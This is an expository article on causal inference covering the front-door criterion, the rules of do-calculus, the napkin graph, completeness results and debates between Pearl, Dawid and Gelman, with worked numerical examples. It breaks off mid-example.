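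A variable can also be both a collider and a common cause. Suppose that doctors recommend the supplement and also give their patients useful treatment. The diagram gains arrows from the visit to the supplement and from the visit to health, which make the visit a common cause of the two. Leaving it out would confound the comparison, but adjusting for it alone would still open the path between worry and illness. The analyst has to adjust for the visit and either worry or illness. The textbook by Pearl and colleagues includes a similar diagram, in which the back-door criterion requires conditioning on a collider.

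Either pair removes the bias, so the analyst can choose the one that is cheaper to measure or gives a more precise estimate. Checking every path by hand would be tedious in a diagram with dozens of variables. Huber recommends DAGitty, a free web application that shows a diagram's open back-door paths and lists the variables to adjust for, if adjustment can work.

### The front-door criterion

Sometimes no measured variable blocks a back-door path. Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer, with a hypothetical gene that causes cancer and makes people crave nicotine. If nobody has measured the gene, the path smoking ← gene → cancer stays open. A plain comparison of smokers with nonsmokers would mix the effect of smoking with that of the gene.

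Suppose, however, that researchers have measured the tar in people's lungs. Write X for smoking, M for tar, Y for cancer and U for the gene. The assumed diagram has the chain X → M → Y, together with arrows from U to X and from U to Y. A variable M, or a set of variables, satisfies the front-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if it meets three conditions:

1. Every path that follows the arrows from X to Y passes through M.
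2. There is no open back-door path from X to M.
3. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

In the example, smoking must cause cancer only through tar, and the gene must affect tar only by making people smoke. No other unmeasured factor can affect both smoking and tar, or both tar and cancer. Real smoking probably does not meet these conditions, but the example is convenient for the mathematics. Javidian and Valtorta's version of the theorem also requires P(x,m) > 0, which means that every combination of smoking and tar must occur in the data, including smokers without tar and nonsmokers with it.

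### Removing the unmeasured variable

The derivation starts by writing the effect as though the gene were known. The joint distribution has one factor per variable:

P(u, x, m, y) = P(u) P(x|u) P(m|x) P(y|m,u)

Setting X deletes P(x|u). Summing over the remaining variables except Y then gives

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_u P(y|m,u) P(u)

The data supply P(m|x), but the inner sum contains U, which nobody has measured. Two independences in the diagram make it possible to remove it:

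- U and M are independent given X, because the gene affects tar only through smoking.
- Y and X are independent given M and U, because smoking affects cancer only through tar, and the gene is the only other source of association between them.

The first step is to split the population by smoking status. By ordinary probability, P(u) = Σ_x′ P(u|x′) P(x′), where x′ runs over all the values of X. The inner sum becomes

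Σ_x′ P(x′) Σ_u P(y|m,u) P(u|x′)

Since Y and X are independent given M and U, P(y|m,u) equals P(y|x′,m,u). Since U and M are independent given X, P(u|x′) equals P(u|x′,m). Making both substitutions gives

Σ_x′ P(x′) Σ_u P(y|x′,m,u) P(u|x′,m)

The sum over u is now an ordinary average over the gene among people with smoking status x′ and tar level m, so it equals P(y|x′,m). The gene has gone, and the result is the front-door formula:

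P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(m|x) Σ_x′ P(y|x′,m) P(x′)

Here x is the value the intervention sets, and x′ stands for what people in the population actually do. The inner sum averages over smokers and nonsmokers in their natural proportions, whatever the value of x.

The key assumptions here are the two independences. Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2026) state them directly as assumptions in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*. They develop new estimators for treatments and intermediate variables that change over time, a setting to which Sjölander and Bellocco extended the front-door criterion in 2013.

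The formula can also be read as two applications of the back-door criterion. For the effect of smoking on tar, the only back-door path is smoking ← gene → cancer ← tar. Cancer is a collider on this path, so the path is already blocked and the raw association P(m|x) is the effect. For the effect of tar on cancer, the back-door path is tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, and conditioning on smoking blocks it. The inner sum is therefore the adjustment formula for the effect of tar on cancer, adjusting for smoking. The outer sum combines the two effects.

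The unmeasured gene does not bias the second part, which compares smokers with tar to smokers without it, and does the same for nonsmokers. According to the diagram, tar depends only on smoking and on chance factors unrelated to the gene, so smokers with and without tar carry the gene equally often.

### Pearl's smoking and tar table

Pearl works through the formula with invented data in his book *Causality*. The blog post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference* reproduces the figures:

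| Group | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsmokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Nonsmokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

Half of the population smokes. Tar is present in 95% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers, so the raw cancer rates are

smokers: 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 90% = 85.25%

nonsmokers: 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.75%

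On these figures smoking looks disastrous. The front-door calculation begins with the effect of tar, averaging over smokers and nonsmokers with a weight of one half each:

with tar: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 85% = 45%

without tar: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%

Tar lowers the risk by five points. The last step weights these two figures by how often smoking and not smoking lead to tar:

everybody smokes: 0.95 × 45% + 0.05 × 50% = 45.25%

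nobody smokes: 0.05 × 45% + 0.95 × 50% = 49.75%

Smoking raises the probability of tar by 90 percentage points, and tar lowers the risk of cancer by five points. Smoking therefore lowers the risk of cancer by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, even though smokers get cancer almost nine times as often as nonsmokers.

A model that includes the gene helps explain the answer. Suppose that half the population carries the gene, that all carriers smoke, and that nobody else does. Carriers have a cancer risk of 90% without tar and 85% with it, and for everyone else the risks are 10% and 5%. This model produces the figures in the table. The gene adds 80 points to the risk at either level of tar, while smoking lowers the risk by 4.5 points through tar, so the raw difference between smokers and nonsmokers is 75.5 points. If everybody had to smoke, half the population would still carry the gene, 95% would have tar,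 and the cancer rate would be 45.25%, the same figure the formula gives without any information about the gene.

The conclusion depends on the diagram here too, because a different diagram also fits the table perfectly. In that diagram, no gene or other common cause connects smoking with cancer, and smoking can also cause cancer by routes other than tar. There is then no back-door path from smoking to cancer, so smoking raises the risk by the full 75.5 points.

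Pearl calls the data "obviously unrealistic" and explains that he designed them to support the theory that a gene is to blame. He expects real studies to find that tar increases the risk among both smokers and nonsmokers, in which case the formula would measure how much harm smoking does. For example, if the rates with and without tar were swapped, tar would raise the risk from 5% to 10% among nonsmokers and from 85% to 90% among smokers, and the front-door formula would give a 4.5 percentage point increase in risk from smoking.

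### Using the formula with real data

The first back-door condition rules out adjusting for anything that the treatment affects, which statisticians have long warned against. The front-door formula uses such a variable, but does not adjust for it in the standard way. Simply comparing smokers with nonsmokers at the same level of tar would give a difference of 80 points at both levels, even further from the front-door answer than the raw comparison. Pearl describes the correct procedure as an adjustment in two or more stages.

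The formula also depends heavily on smokers without tar and nonsmokers with it. A sample of 1,000 with the shares in Pearl's table would include only 25 of each, and most of the estimate's uncertainty comes from the cancer rates in these two groups. The standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the sample could not reliably distinguish the 4.5-point reduction from no effect. If every smoker had tar and no nonsmoker did, both groups would be empty and the formula could not be computed even with unlimited data. The front-door method therefore needs an intermediate variable that responds to treatment but also varies for unrelated reasons.

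When the variables are continuous and the relationships linear, Pearl's formula becomes a product of two regression coefficients. Suppose that

M = aX + e

Y = bM + V

where V includes the effect of the unmeasured confounder and may be correlated with X, while e is independent of both X and V. The effect of one more unit of X on Y is ab. A regression of M on X gives a. A regression of Y on both M and X gives b as the coefficient of M, because once X is in the regression, the remaining variation in M comes from e and has nothing to do with the confounder. The coefficient of X in that second regression absorbs the confounding, and the analyst ignores it.

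The conditions need not hold in the whole population. Huber points out that it is enough for them to hold among people who share the same values of some measured variables, which may affect treatment, intermediate variable and outcome alike. A hazardous workplace, for example, might both leave tar in the lungs and cause cancer in other ways, which would violate the third condition. If the researchers have recorded where people work, they can apply the front-door formula within each type of workplace and average the results. With W for the measured variables, this gives

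P(y|do(x)) = Σ_w P(w) Σ_m P(m|x,w) Σ_x′ P(y|x′,m,w) P(x′|w)

Here the investigator need only assume that no further unmeasured factor violates the conditions among people in the same type of workplace. The derivation is the same as before, except that every factor other than P(w) is also conditioned on w. The intervention does not change P(w), because smoking does not affect where people work.

Removing an unmeasured variable this way requires spotting the right substitutions, which is manageable with four variables but difficult in larger diagrams, where several unmeasured causes may overlap. Pearl found derivations by the three rules of do-calculus "much more convenient" than this kind of algebra.

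## What do-calculus adds

Do-calculus replaces this algebra with three rules for rewriting an expression that contains the do-operator. An investigator applies them, along with the ordinary rules of probability, until the do-operator is gone. The rules solve some problems that neither the back-door nor the front-door criterion can solve. If the rules cannot remove the do-operator, no formula based on the observed distribution is valid for every model with that diagram.

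### The three rules

The rules refer to four sets of variables, X, Y, Z and W, with no members in common. Y is the outcome, X holds variables that somebody has already set, and W holds variables that somebody has observed. X and W may be empty. Each rule changes how Z appears, and each has a condition to check in a copy of the diagram with some arrows removed. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states them as follows:

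1. Dropping an observation: P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X.
2. Exchanging an action for an observation: P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Dropping an action: P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the diagram without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z(W). Here Z(W) means the members of Z that have no effect, direct or indirect, on any member of W once the arrows into X are gone.

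All three equations also work from right to left, so an investigator can add an observation or an action as well as drop one.

Rule 1 is ordinary d-separation in the diagram that remains after we set X. Rule 2 removes the arrows out of Z, and with them Z's effects, so any remaining association between Z and Y comes from back-door paths. If X and W block those paths, Y has the same distribution whether we observe Z or set it. Rule 3 removes the arrows into Z, which leaves only the paths along which setting Z could affect Y. Tucci's *Introduction to Judea Pearl's Do-Calculus* (2013) proves this rule by attaching a switch to each variable in Z, much like the variable F in the back-door proof, and showing that Y does not depend on the switches.

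The exception in rule 3 is easy to overlook, but ignoring it can give a wrong answer. Suppose doctors give severe cases a drug that causes drowsiness and has no effect on recovery. If the drug were instead assigned regardless of severity, drowsiness would not help predict recovery. In ordinary hospital records it does, because drowsy patients have usually had the drug and so are usually severe cases. It would therefore be a mistake to replace P(recovery|do(drug), drowsy) with P(recovery|drowsy). Rule 3 doesn't allow this step because the drug affects drowsiness, so the arrow from severity to the drug stays in the diagram and leaves a path open between drug and recovery.

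*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2006) shows that rule 1 is redundant. Removing arrows can only separate more variables, so whenever the condition for rule 1 holds, the conditions for rules 2 and 3 also hold. Instead of using rule 1 to drop an observation, an investigator can turn it into an action by rule 2 and then drop the action by rule 3.

The back-door formula takes one use of each of these two rules. With Z as the adjustment variables, ordinary probability gives

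P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z|do(x))

Rule 2 turns P(y|do(x),z) into P(y|x,z) if Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Rule 3 turns P(z|do(x)) into P(z) if Z contains no descendant of X.

### The front-door formula by the rules

Mao and Little (2025), in *Front-door Reducibility*, derive the front-door formula from the same two rules. In the smoking example, X is smoking, M is tar, Y is cancer, and the gene is an unmeasured cause of X and Y. The derivation starts from

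P(y|do(x)) = Σ_m P(y|do(x), m) P(m|do(x))

and continues as follows:

1. P(m|do(x)) = P(m|x), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of smoking, the only path from smoking to tar runs through the gene and cancer, and cancer is a collider.
2. P(y|do(x), m) = P(y|do(x), do(m)), by rule 2. Without the arrows into smoking and out of tar, no path joins tar to cancer.
3. P(y|do(x), do(m)) = P(y|do(m)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into smoking and into tar, no path joins smoking to anything.
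4. P(y|do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y|do(m), x′) P(x′|do(m)), by ordinary probability.
5. P(y|do(m), x′) = P(y|m, x′), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of tar, the only path from tar to cancer runs back through smoking, which blocks it.
6. P(x′|do(m)) = P(x′), by rule 3. Without the arrow into tar, the only path from tar to smoking has a collider at cancer.

Combining these results gives the front-door formula. The gene never appears in the algebra because the investigator uses it only to check paths. But step 2 introduces an intervention on tar that wasn't part of the original question, and nothing in the rules indicates that this will help. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl (2006) count this as a disadvantage of the calculus, because users have to devise their own proof strategy.

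### The napkin diagram

The simplest well-known problem that neither criterion can solve is the "napkin", which Pearl and Mackenzie discuss in *The Book of Why*. Its graph has the chain W → Z → X → Y, a hidden common cause of W and X, and another of W and Y.

As an invented example, suppose a clinic asks 1,000 people to fill in a health questionnaire. It sends a letter offering treatment to 80% of those with high scores and 20% of those with low scores, choosing at random within each group. W is the score, Z the letter, X the treatment and Y good health a year later. Anxious people report more symptoms and are readier to accept treatment. Ill people also report more symptoms, and are less likely to be in good health a year later. Nobody has recorded who is anxious or ill. The numbers in good health after a year are:

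| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, letter | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Low score, no letter | 36 of 40 (90%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
| High score, letter | 264 of 400 (66%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| High score, no letter | 33 of 50 (66%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| Everybody | 351 of 510 (69%) | 300 of 490 (61%) |

In the model behind these figures, treatment raises everyone's chance of good health by 10 percentage points. The raw comparison gives an estimate of about 8 points. Adjusting for the score gives 15, adjusting for the letter gives 12, and adjusting for both gives 15.

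No adjustment works because there are two back-door paths:

treatment ← letter ← score ← illness → health

treatment ← anxiety → score ← illness → health

The analyst must condition on the score or the letter to block the upper path. But the score is a collider on the lower path and the letter is a descendant of the score, so conditioning on either opens the lower path. The front-door criterion does not help, because nobody has measured a variable between treatment and health.

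The rules give this formula, for any fixed value z:

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_w P(x,y|z,w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x|z,w) P(w)

Take z to be "letter". Among low scorers with a letter, 20 of 50 took the treatment and 18 of 50 both took it and were in good health. Among high scorers with a letter, the figures are 400 and 264 of 600. Low scorers are a quarter of the population, so

treated: (0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.44) / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.667) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 70%

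untreated: (0.25 × 0.48 + 0.75 × 0.16) / (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.333) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%

The difference is the correct ten points. The derivation has three steps:

P(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(z), do(x)), by rule 3

= P(y|do(z), x), by rule 2

= P(x,y|do(z)) / P(x|do(z)), by ordinary probability

The first step adds an action, sending everybody a letter. This does not change the treatment's effect on health, because letters affect health only through treatment. Once everybody gets a letter, the score no longer influences who is treated. It is then a collider with no descendants, and since nobody conditions on it, it blocks the remaining back-door path. Treated and untreated people are therefore comparable, which justifies the second step. The clinic did not send everybody a letter, but the score blocks every back-door path from letter to treatment and health, so adjusting for the score gives both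 the numerator and the denominator.

Setting z to "no letter" gives 0.21/0.30 and 0.42/0.70, again 70% and 60%. The two answers agree because the diagram has no arrow from letter to health. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Inference with the Napkin Graph* that the letter resembles an instrumental variable, but that this formula needs none of the extra assumptions economists usually add. The formula does need the two hidden causes to be separate. If anxious people also recovered more slowly for reasons unrelated to treatment, anxiety would directly confound treatment and health, and the second step would fail.

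### Completeness

An investigator who fails to find a derivation may have missed one that exists. Pearl conjectured in 1995 that whenever an effect is identifiable, some sequence of the rules produces a formula for it. Huang and Valtorta, and separately Shpitser and Pearl, proved this in 2006. Both proofs use an algorithm that returns a formula whenever one exists and fails otherwise. Each step of the algorithm corresponds to a series of applications of the rules.

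The algorithm first sorts the observed variables into groups, putting two variables together if a hidden common cause links them, directly or through other variables. In the smoking example, smoking and cancer form one group and tar another. The joint distribution is a product with one factor per group:

P(x,m,y) = P(m|x) × [P(x) P(y|x,m)]

The factor in brackets is the distribution of smoking and cancer when somebody sets the level of tar. The algorithm sums over smoking to get the distribution of cancer alone, which it can do because smoking has no direct effect on cancer. This leaves Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y|x′,m). Multiplying by P(m|x) and summing over tar gives the front-door formula.

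If tar is removed from the diagram, smoking affects cancer directly and the gene still affects both. There is then only one group, and the algorithm cannot sum over smoking because smoking affects cancer within that group. The rules don't apply directly either. Exchanging do(x) for x requires that no back-door path be open, but the path through the gene is open. Dropping do(x) requires that smoking have no effect on cancer.

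No indirect method could work either. The example of the hospital that never recorded severity has a diagram of the same shape, and two models of that hospital produced identical records even though treatment helped patients in one and harmed them in the other.

Shpitser and Pearl construct such a pair for every diagram in which the algorithm fails. They call the structure that makes it fail a hedge. A hedge consists of a set of variables linked by hidden common causes, including at least one treatment variable, and a smaller linked set inside it that includes no treatment variables. Both sets feed into the same variables, which are outcome variables or affect them. An effect is identifiable exactly when its diagram contains no hedge, either for the effect itself or for the effect of some of the treatment variables on some of the outcome variables.

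Shpitser and Pearl also prove completeness for effects among people with a particular observed characteristic, such as a test result that a doctor sees before choosing the next treatment. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes software that runs their algorithm, so users don't have to search for derivations by hand.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The algorithm takes the diagram as given. If the clinic's letters also persuaded people to exercise, the napkin formula would still produce a number, but that number would not be the effect of the treatment.

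The theorem also allows the equations to have any form, so a failure means only that the diagram and the observed distribution are not enough to determine the effect. A researcher who can also assume, say, that a letter never discourages anyone from taking treatment may be able to calculate an effect for part of the population. In other cases, the data may at least set bounds on the effect.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the investigator knows the joint distribution of all the observed variables. But data often come from several sources, and the rules can help combine them. In Pearl's example, somebody wants to apply the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older. If the two populations differ only in age, the rules show that the effect in New York is the average of the trial's results for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution.

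For some combinations of sources, however, the rules are not complete. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, prove this with the diagram W ← X ← U → Z → T, where U is hidden. Suppose three surveys cover X and Z, X and T, and Z and W, and somebody wants the joint distribution of W and T. If each variable has two values, the correlation between W and T is

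corr(X,T) × corr(Z,W) / corr(X,Z)

When X and Z are uncorrelated, this becomes zero divided by zero, but W and T must then be independent, so the answer is obvious. Kivva and colleagues show that the surveys always determine the answer, but that no single formula using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division covers every case. The rules can produce only formulas of that kind. Kivva and colleagues also confirm that the rules are complete for the original problem, which has one complete observed distribution.

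### Correct formulas that are hard to estimate

Completeness is unrelated to how much data a formula needs. In the clinic example, setting z to "letter" means using 50 low scorers to represent 250, and only 20 of those 50 took the treatment. With unlimited data, any value of z would give the same answer, but in a real sample the choice affects the precision. Guo and colleagues develop estimators that combine the different values of z. In simple simulations, this reduced the variance by a factor of almost three compared with estimators that ignore the fact that every value should give the same answer.

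Larger diagrams can produce formulas that are hard to use. Mao and Little give an example with eight observed variables in which the algorithm's formula for the joint effect of two treatments multiplies seven distributions and sums over seven variables. One of those distributions is that of the outcome given the other seven observed variables. Even if each variable had only two values, the investigator would have to estimate the outcome's distribution for 128 combinations of values.

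For the same diagram, Mao and Little treat the two treatments as a single variable, ignore four of the others, and apply the front-door formula. The resulting formula uses three distributions, and the outcome now depends on three variables with eight combinations of values. Their algorithm searches for such simplifications, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The merged formula gives the effect of setting both treatments together, not the effect of either one alone.

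Some identifiable effects do not reduce to the front-door form under Mao and Little's conditions. In one of their examples, the correct formula applies the front-door formula within each level of a measured variable, just as the smoking example applies it within each type of workplace.

The front-door formula can be valid for diagrams that don't meet Mao and Little's conditions, although they state that it can't. Suppose X is unconnected to anything, while a hidden factor affects both M and Y. The open path between M and Y violates the front-door criterion, but the formula reduces to P(y), which is correct because X has no effect. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) sets out weaker conditions under which the formula holds, and *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives another case in which the formula is correct for a set of variables that fails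 Pearl's criterion.

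## The view that ordinary probability is enough

Some statisticians and machine-learning researchers think that causal inference needs neither do-calculus nor the do-operator. They agree with Pearl that the distribution of the observed data cannot by itself give the effect of an action. They therefore use a larger probability distribution that covers both the world that produced the data and a world in which somebody intervenes. The investigator states how the two worlds are related, then uses ordinary probability to infer the effect.

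### One distribution for two worlds

Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, build such a model from a causal diagram. They draw the diagram once for the people in the data and give each variable parameters that fix its distribution given its direct causes. They then draw a second copy for the world after the intervention, with the treatment set to a chosen value and the arrows into it erased. Every variable except the treatment keeps the same parameters in the second copy, so the observed data are informative about what happens after the intervention.

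Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, work through an example about aspirin. In a survey, people report how severe a headache was at first (Z), how much aspirin they took (X) and how long the headache lasted (Y). In logarithms, the model is

log X = a log Z + e_X

log Y = b log Z − c log X + e_Y

The e terms are independent, normally distributed noise. Both a and b are positive, because people with worse headaches take more aspirin and worse headaches last longer. The number c measures how well aspirin works. Fitting a line to log duration against log dose, without severity, gives a slope of

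ab Var(log Z) / (a² Var(log Z) + Var(e_X)) − c

The first term is positive whatever aspirin does, so duration rises with dose even if c is zero. (The paper's formula has an algebraic slip that does not affect this point.) In the paper's simulation, a is 1.5, b is 2.68 and c is 1, while log Z and e_X have standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.07, which gives a slope of about 0.63. People who took twice as much aspirin as others had headaches that lasted about 55% longer, although doubling anybody's dose would have halved the headache. If aspirin did nothing, their headaches would have lasted about three times as long as the others' headaches.

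For the world in which somebody assigns a dose x*, write q for the distributions and mark the variables with an asterisk. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make three assumptions about it:

1. q(z) = p(z), so initial headaches are as severe as before.
2. X* equals x* whatever the severity.
3. q(y|x,z) = p(y|x,z), so a headache of given severity, treated with a given dose, lasts as long as before.

With θ for all the parameters, the joint distribution of the parameters, the survey and the new world is

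p(θ) × Π_i p(z_i|θ) p(x_i|z_i,θ) p(y_i|x_i,z_i,θ) × p(z*|θ) p(y*|x*,z*,θ)

The survey gives estimates of the parameters, including c. Averaging over severity in the new world then gives an expected duration proportional to (x*)^(−c). Doubling the assigned dose halves the expected duration if c is 1 and has no effect on it if c is 0, as it should.

This calculation doesn't use the do-operator, but its last two factors are Pearl's truncated factorization, because the new world keeps the distributions of severity and duration and drops p(x|z), the rule by which people chose their doses.

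### Where the causal assumption enters

The third assumption contains most of the causal content. Probability theory does not require q(y|x,z) to equal p(y|x,z). The modeller assumes they are equal, believing that the mechanism for duration is the same in both worlds and that people who chose different doses for equally severe headaches were otherwise alike. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe how this can fail. If people with a fever take more aspirin, and a fever also indicates a type of headache that responds differently to aspirin, then p(y|x,z) mixes the effect of the dose with that of the headache type. The two-world calculation can still be done, but its answer will be misleading.

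The first assumption is causal too. Suppose Z were the level of prostaglandins, the substances through which aspirin mainly relieves pain, measured after people took the tablets. Setting q(z) = p(z) would leave out the main way aspirin works. The modeller should instead write q(z|x) = p(z|x), which makes the effect equal to the raw association between dose and duration. Both versions are valid probability distributions and fit the survey equally well.

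Lattimore and Rohde make the same point with a table of 850 patients that shows Simpson's paradox. When the third variable is a cause of treatment and outcome, adjustment gives success rates of 43.8% without the treatment and 63.6% with it. The two-world model with flat priors gives 43.9% and 63.0%, and the small differences come from the priors. When the third variable is a consequence of treatment, both methods give success rates of about 56% without the treatment and 54% with it.

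### What the two-world model gains and loses

Writing out both worlds has practical advantages. The posterior distribution includes the uncertainty from a small sample, whereas an identification formula requires a separate step to estimate it. The modeller can describe interventions less drastic than fixing a dose. If a health department recommends more aspirin, people will still take more for worse headaches, so the modeller replaces p(x|z) with a new distribution that depends on severity. The modeller can also combine trial and survey data in one model.

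Counterfactual questions allow a similar choice. Suppose a friend with a headache took aspirin before an exam, the headache lasted for hours, and she wonders what a larger dose would have done. Severity should be the same in the actual and imagined cases because it is the same headache. Whether e_Y should also be the same depends on what it stands for. Her constitution would not have changed, but a different tablet might have contained slightly more or less of the drug than its label stated. Pearl's standard definition keeps all such terms fixed, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider too restrictive.

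Keeping the noise fixed also requires assumptions that cannot be tested with the survey data. Let ε be the ratio of a headache's duration to the median for its severity and dose. Since ε and 1/ε have the same distribution in this model, the data would look the same if large doses replaced ε with 1/ε. If someone's headache lasted 10% longer than the median at a small dose, then with a large dose it might have lasted 10% longer than the large-dose median, or 9% shorter.

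The Bayesian method also gives an answer when an effect is not identifiable, which Lattimore and Rohde count as an advantage. Take the hospital that lost its notes on severity and knows only that 58% of 500 treated and 72% of 500 untreated patients recovered. Let u be the unknown recovery rate that the untreated patients would have had with treatment, and v the rate that the treated would have had without it. The effect of treating everybody is

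(0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5u) − (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5v)

If the analyst thinks every value of u and v from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and treats them as independent, the estimate is a loss of 7 points with a standard deviation of about 20. A million more records of the same kind would barely change that standard deviation, because it comes from the prior. This approach lets an analyst use real knowledge of u and v. Without such knowledge, it produces a number that may look like a finding, whereas do-calculus would have shown that the data cannot settle the question.

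Unmeasured variables cause practical trouble even when the effect is identifiable. In the front-door problem, the two-world model contains a value of the hidden gene for every person in the data. Lattimore and Rohde eliminate this variable with algebra much like Pearl's and call the result "a distinctly *Pearlian*" expression. They concede that they have no systematic way to find such simplifications, and suggest adapting Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also regard do-calculus as a useful set of shortcuts. Its rules follow from probability theory and the definition of an intervention, so an investigator could derive the same results without them, though perhaps with much more work.

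### Dawid's regime indicator

The statistician Philip Dawid has developed another version of the view over more than twenty years. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) treats causal inference as "assisted decision making". Someone choosing between treatments needs to know the distribution of outcomes under each, and wants to learn it from records of people whose treatments were chosen in some other way.

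Dawid adds a variable F to the model to show which regime is operating. For a treatment with two values, F can be 1 (somebody imposes treatment), 0 (somebody withholds it) or idle (doctors and patients choose as usual). F has no probability distribution, because the decision-maker sets it. It is the same switch that appears in the proof of the back-door criterion. For the hospital with severity Z, treatment X and recovery Y, the causal assumptions are that

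- Z is independent of F
- Y is independent of F given X and Z

The first means that imposing a treatment does not change how severe the cases are. The second means that patients of equal severity who get the same treatment recover equally often, whether somebody imposed it or a doctor chose it in the usual way. The adjustment formula follows in two lines:

P(y|F=x) = Σ_z P(y|x, z, F=x) P(z|F=x)

= Σ_z P(y|x, z, F=idle) P(z|F=idle)

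Every term in the last line comes from the hospital's records. Dawid also explains why those records cannot confirm the second assumption. He distinguishes the treatment a patient was going to receive from the one actually applied. A test would have to compare patients who were meant to get the drug and did with patients who got it but were not meant to, and observational data contain no patients of the second kind.

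Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, agrees that F can replace the do-operator, and that Dawid's framework therefore handles interventions as well as do-calculus does. He takes the framework to promise to avoid causal language, and objects that it cannot, because the graph to which F is attached must already contain causal information. Reversing all three arrows in the hospital diagram gives another diagram that also implies no independences among the variables, so no data on them could favour one over the other. Yet when F is attached to treatment, severity is independent of F in the original diagram, whereas in the reversed one severity depends on F and recovery does not.

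Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Pearl*, answers that he never proposed adding F to an observational graph. He starts from a graph that includes F and already encodes his causal assumptions. In his view, Pearl does the same but doesn't draw the F variables, so the two "essentially agree" about the starting point. This seems right, and Dawid had already warned in his 2020 paper that getting from observed independences to a graph with regimes requires strong assumptions. Pearl's example remains a good argument against trying to do so without them.

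Their remaining disagreement is partly about psychology. Pearl writes that after 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still cannot look at a list of independences and be sure that nothing is missing. He has no such trouble with a diagram, and concludes that people store causal knowledge as a record of which variables respond to which. Dawid replies that conditions on F express intuitive ideas and state assumptions that Pearl's diagrams leave implicit. They also disagree about causes that nobody can manipulate. Pearl wants to be able to state that the moon causes tides, whereas Dawid would look for relationships, such as Newton's laws, that stay the same across many settings. Pearl adds that Dawid's framework excludes counterfactual questions about individuals, but Dawid doubts that structural models can answer them unambiguously.

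Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, connect Dawid's approach with potential outcomes by giving an essentially equivalent version of his theory. They also found that some steps in his proofs need a further condition on which combinations of interventions are possible. This condition is met if treatments follow a time order and the last intervention can always be called off, so his conclusions still hold in ordinary cases.

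### Gelman and Pearl in January 2019

The statistician Andrew Gelman started a more public argument with his review, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*. He was baffled that Pearl kept taking statistical problems and "wrapping them in a causal structure". Pearl replied the next day that nobody could answer a causal question "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". *More on Gelman's views of causal inference* (Pearl, 2019) reprints much of what followed.

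Gelman had recommended that Pearl recognize what statisticians achieve with hierarchical regression, machine learning and poststratification, which reweights the results for subgroups to match a target population. Pearl refused, arguing that these tools cannot represent causal assumptions and so cannot solve any causal problem. Gelman replied that they agreed, which Pearl called a great relief. Gelman said that data analysis alone could not solve causal problems, and that causal inference needed both assumptions about causal structure and models of data and measurement. He had meant the apparatus of statistics to include the assumptions that give a regression its causal interpretation.

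Poststratification shows how much of the quarrel was about credit. The book described problems such as applying a Los Angeles trial to New York as formerly hopeless, and Gelman could fairly point out that Pearl's formula for doing so is poststratification by age, an existing method. But Pearl is right that somebody must first decide which variables to stratify on. Reweighting by a variable that the treatment changes could give a wrong answer, and the error can't be detected from the weights.

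Pearl then divided the work on assumptions into stating them and deriving a formula from them. He complained that the researchers Gelman admired skip the derivation and assume ignorability because it justifies a familiar estimate. Gelman instead called this a division of labour between people with different interests. He later protested that he had never denied the need for identification and that his textbook with Jennifer Hill had three chapters on causal inference.

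Gelman and Pearl did not settle whether scientists could already answer questions such as whether a drug cured an illness. Gelman thought scientists plainly could, while Pearl thought they had managed only by trial and error, without mathematical analysis. Gelman also doubted that the do-operator makes sense for every variable. He understood setting a drug to "taken", but not setting a person's weight or hours of study, because the result depends on how somebody changes them.

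### Education, skill and salary

During the exchange, Pearl posed a test problem in which education (X) affects skill (Z), and skill alone determines salary (Y). He asked Gelman, or any reader, to find the effect of education on salary from perfect observational data on all three, working step by step without a graph. He later noted that nobody had tried.

For some invented numbers, let 70% of graduates and 30% of other people be highly skilled, and let 80% of the highly skilled and 30% of the rest earn a high salary. Pearl's diagram is the chain X → Z → Y with no unmeasured common causes. Deleting the factor for education gives

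P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(z|x) P(y|z) = P(y|x)

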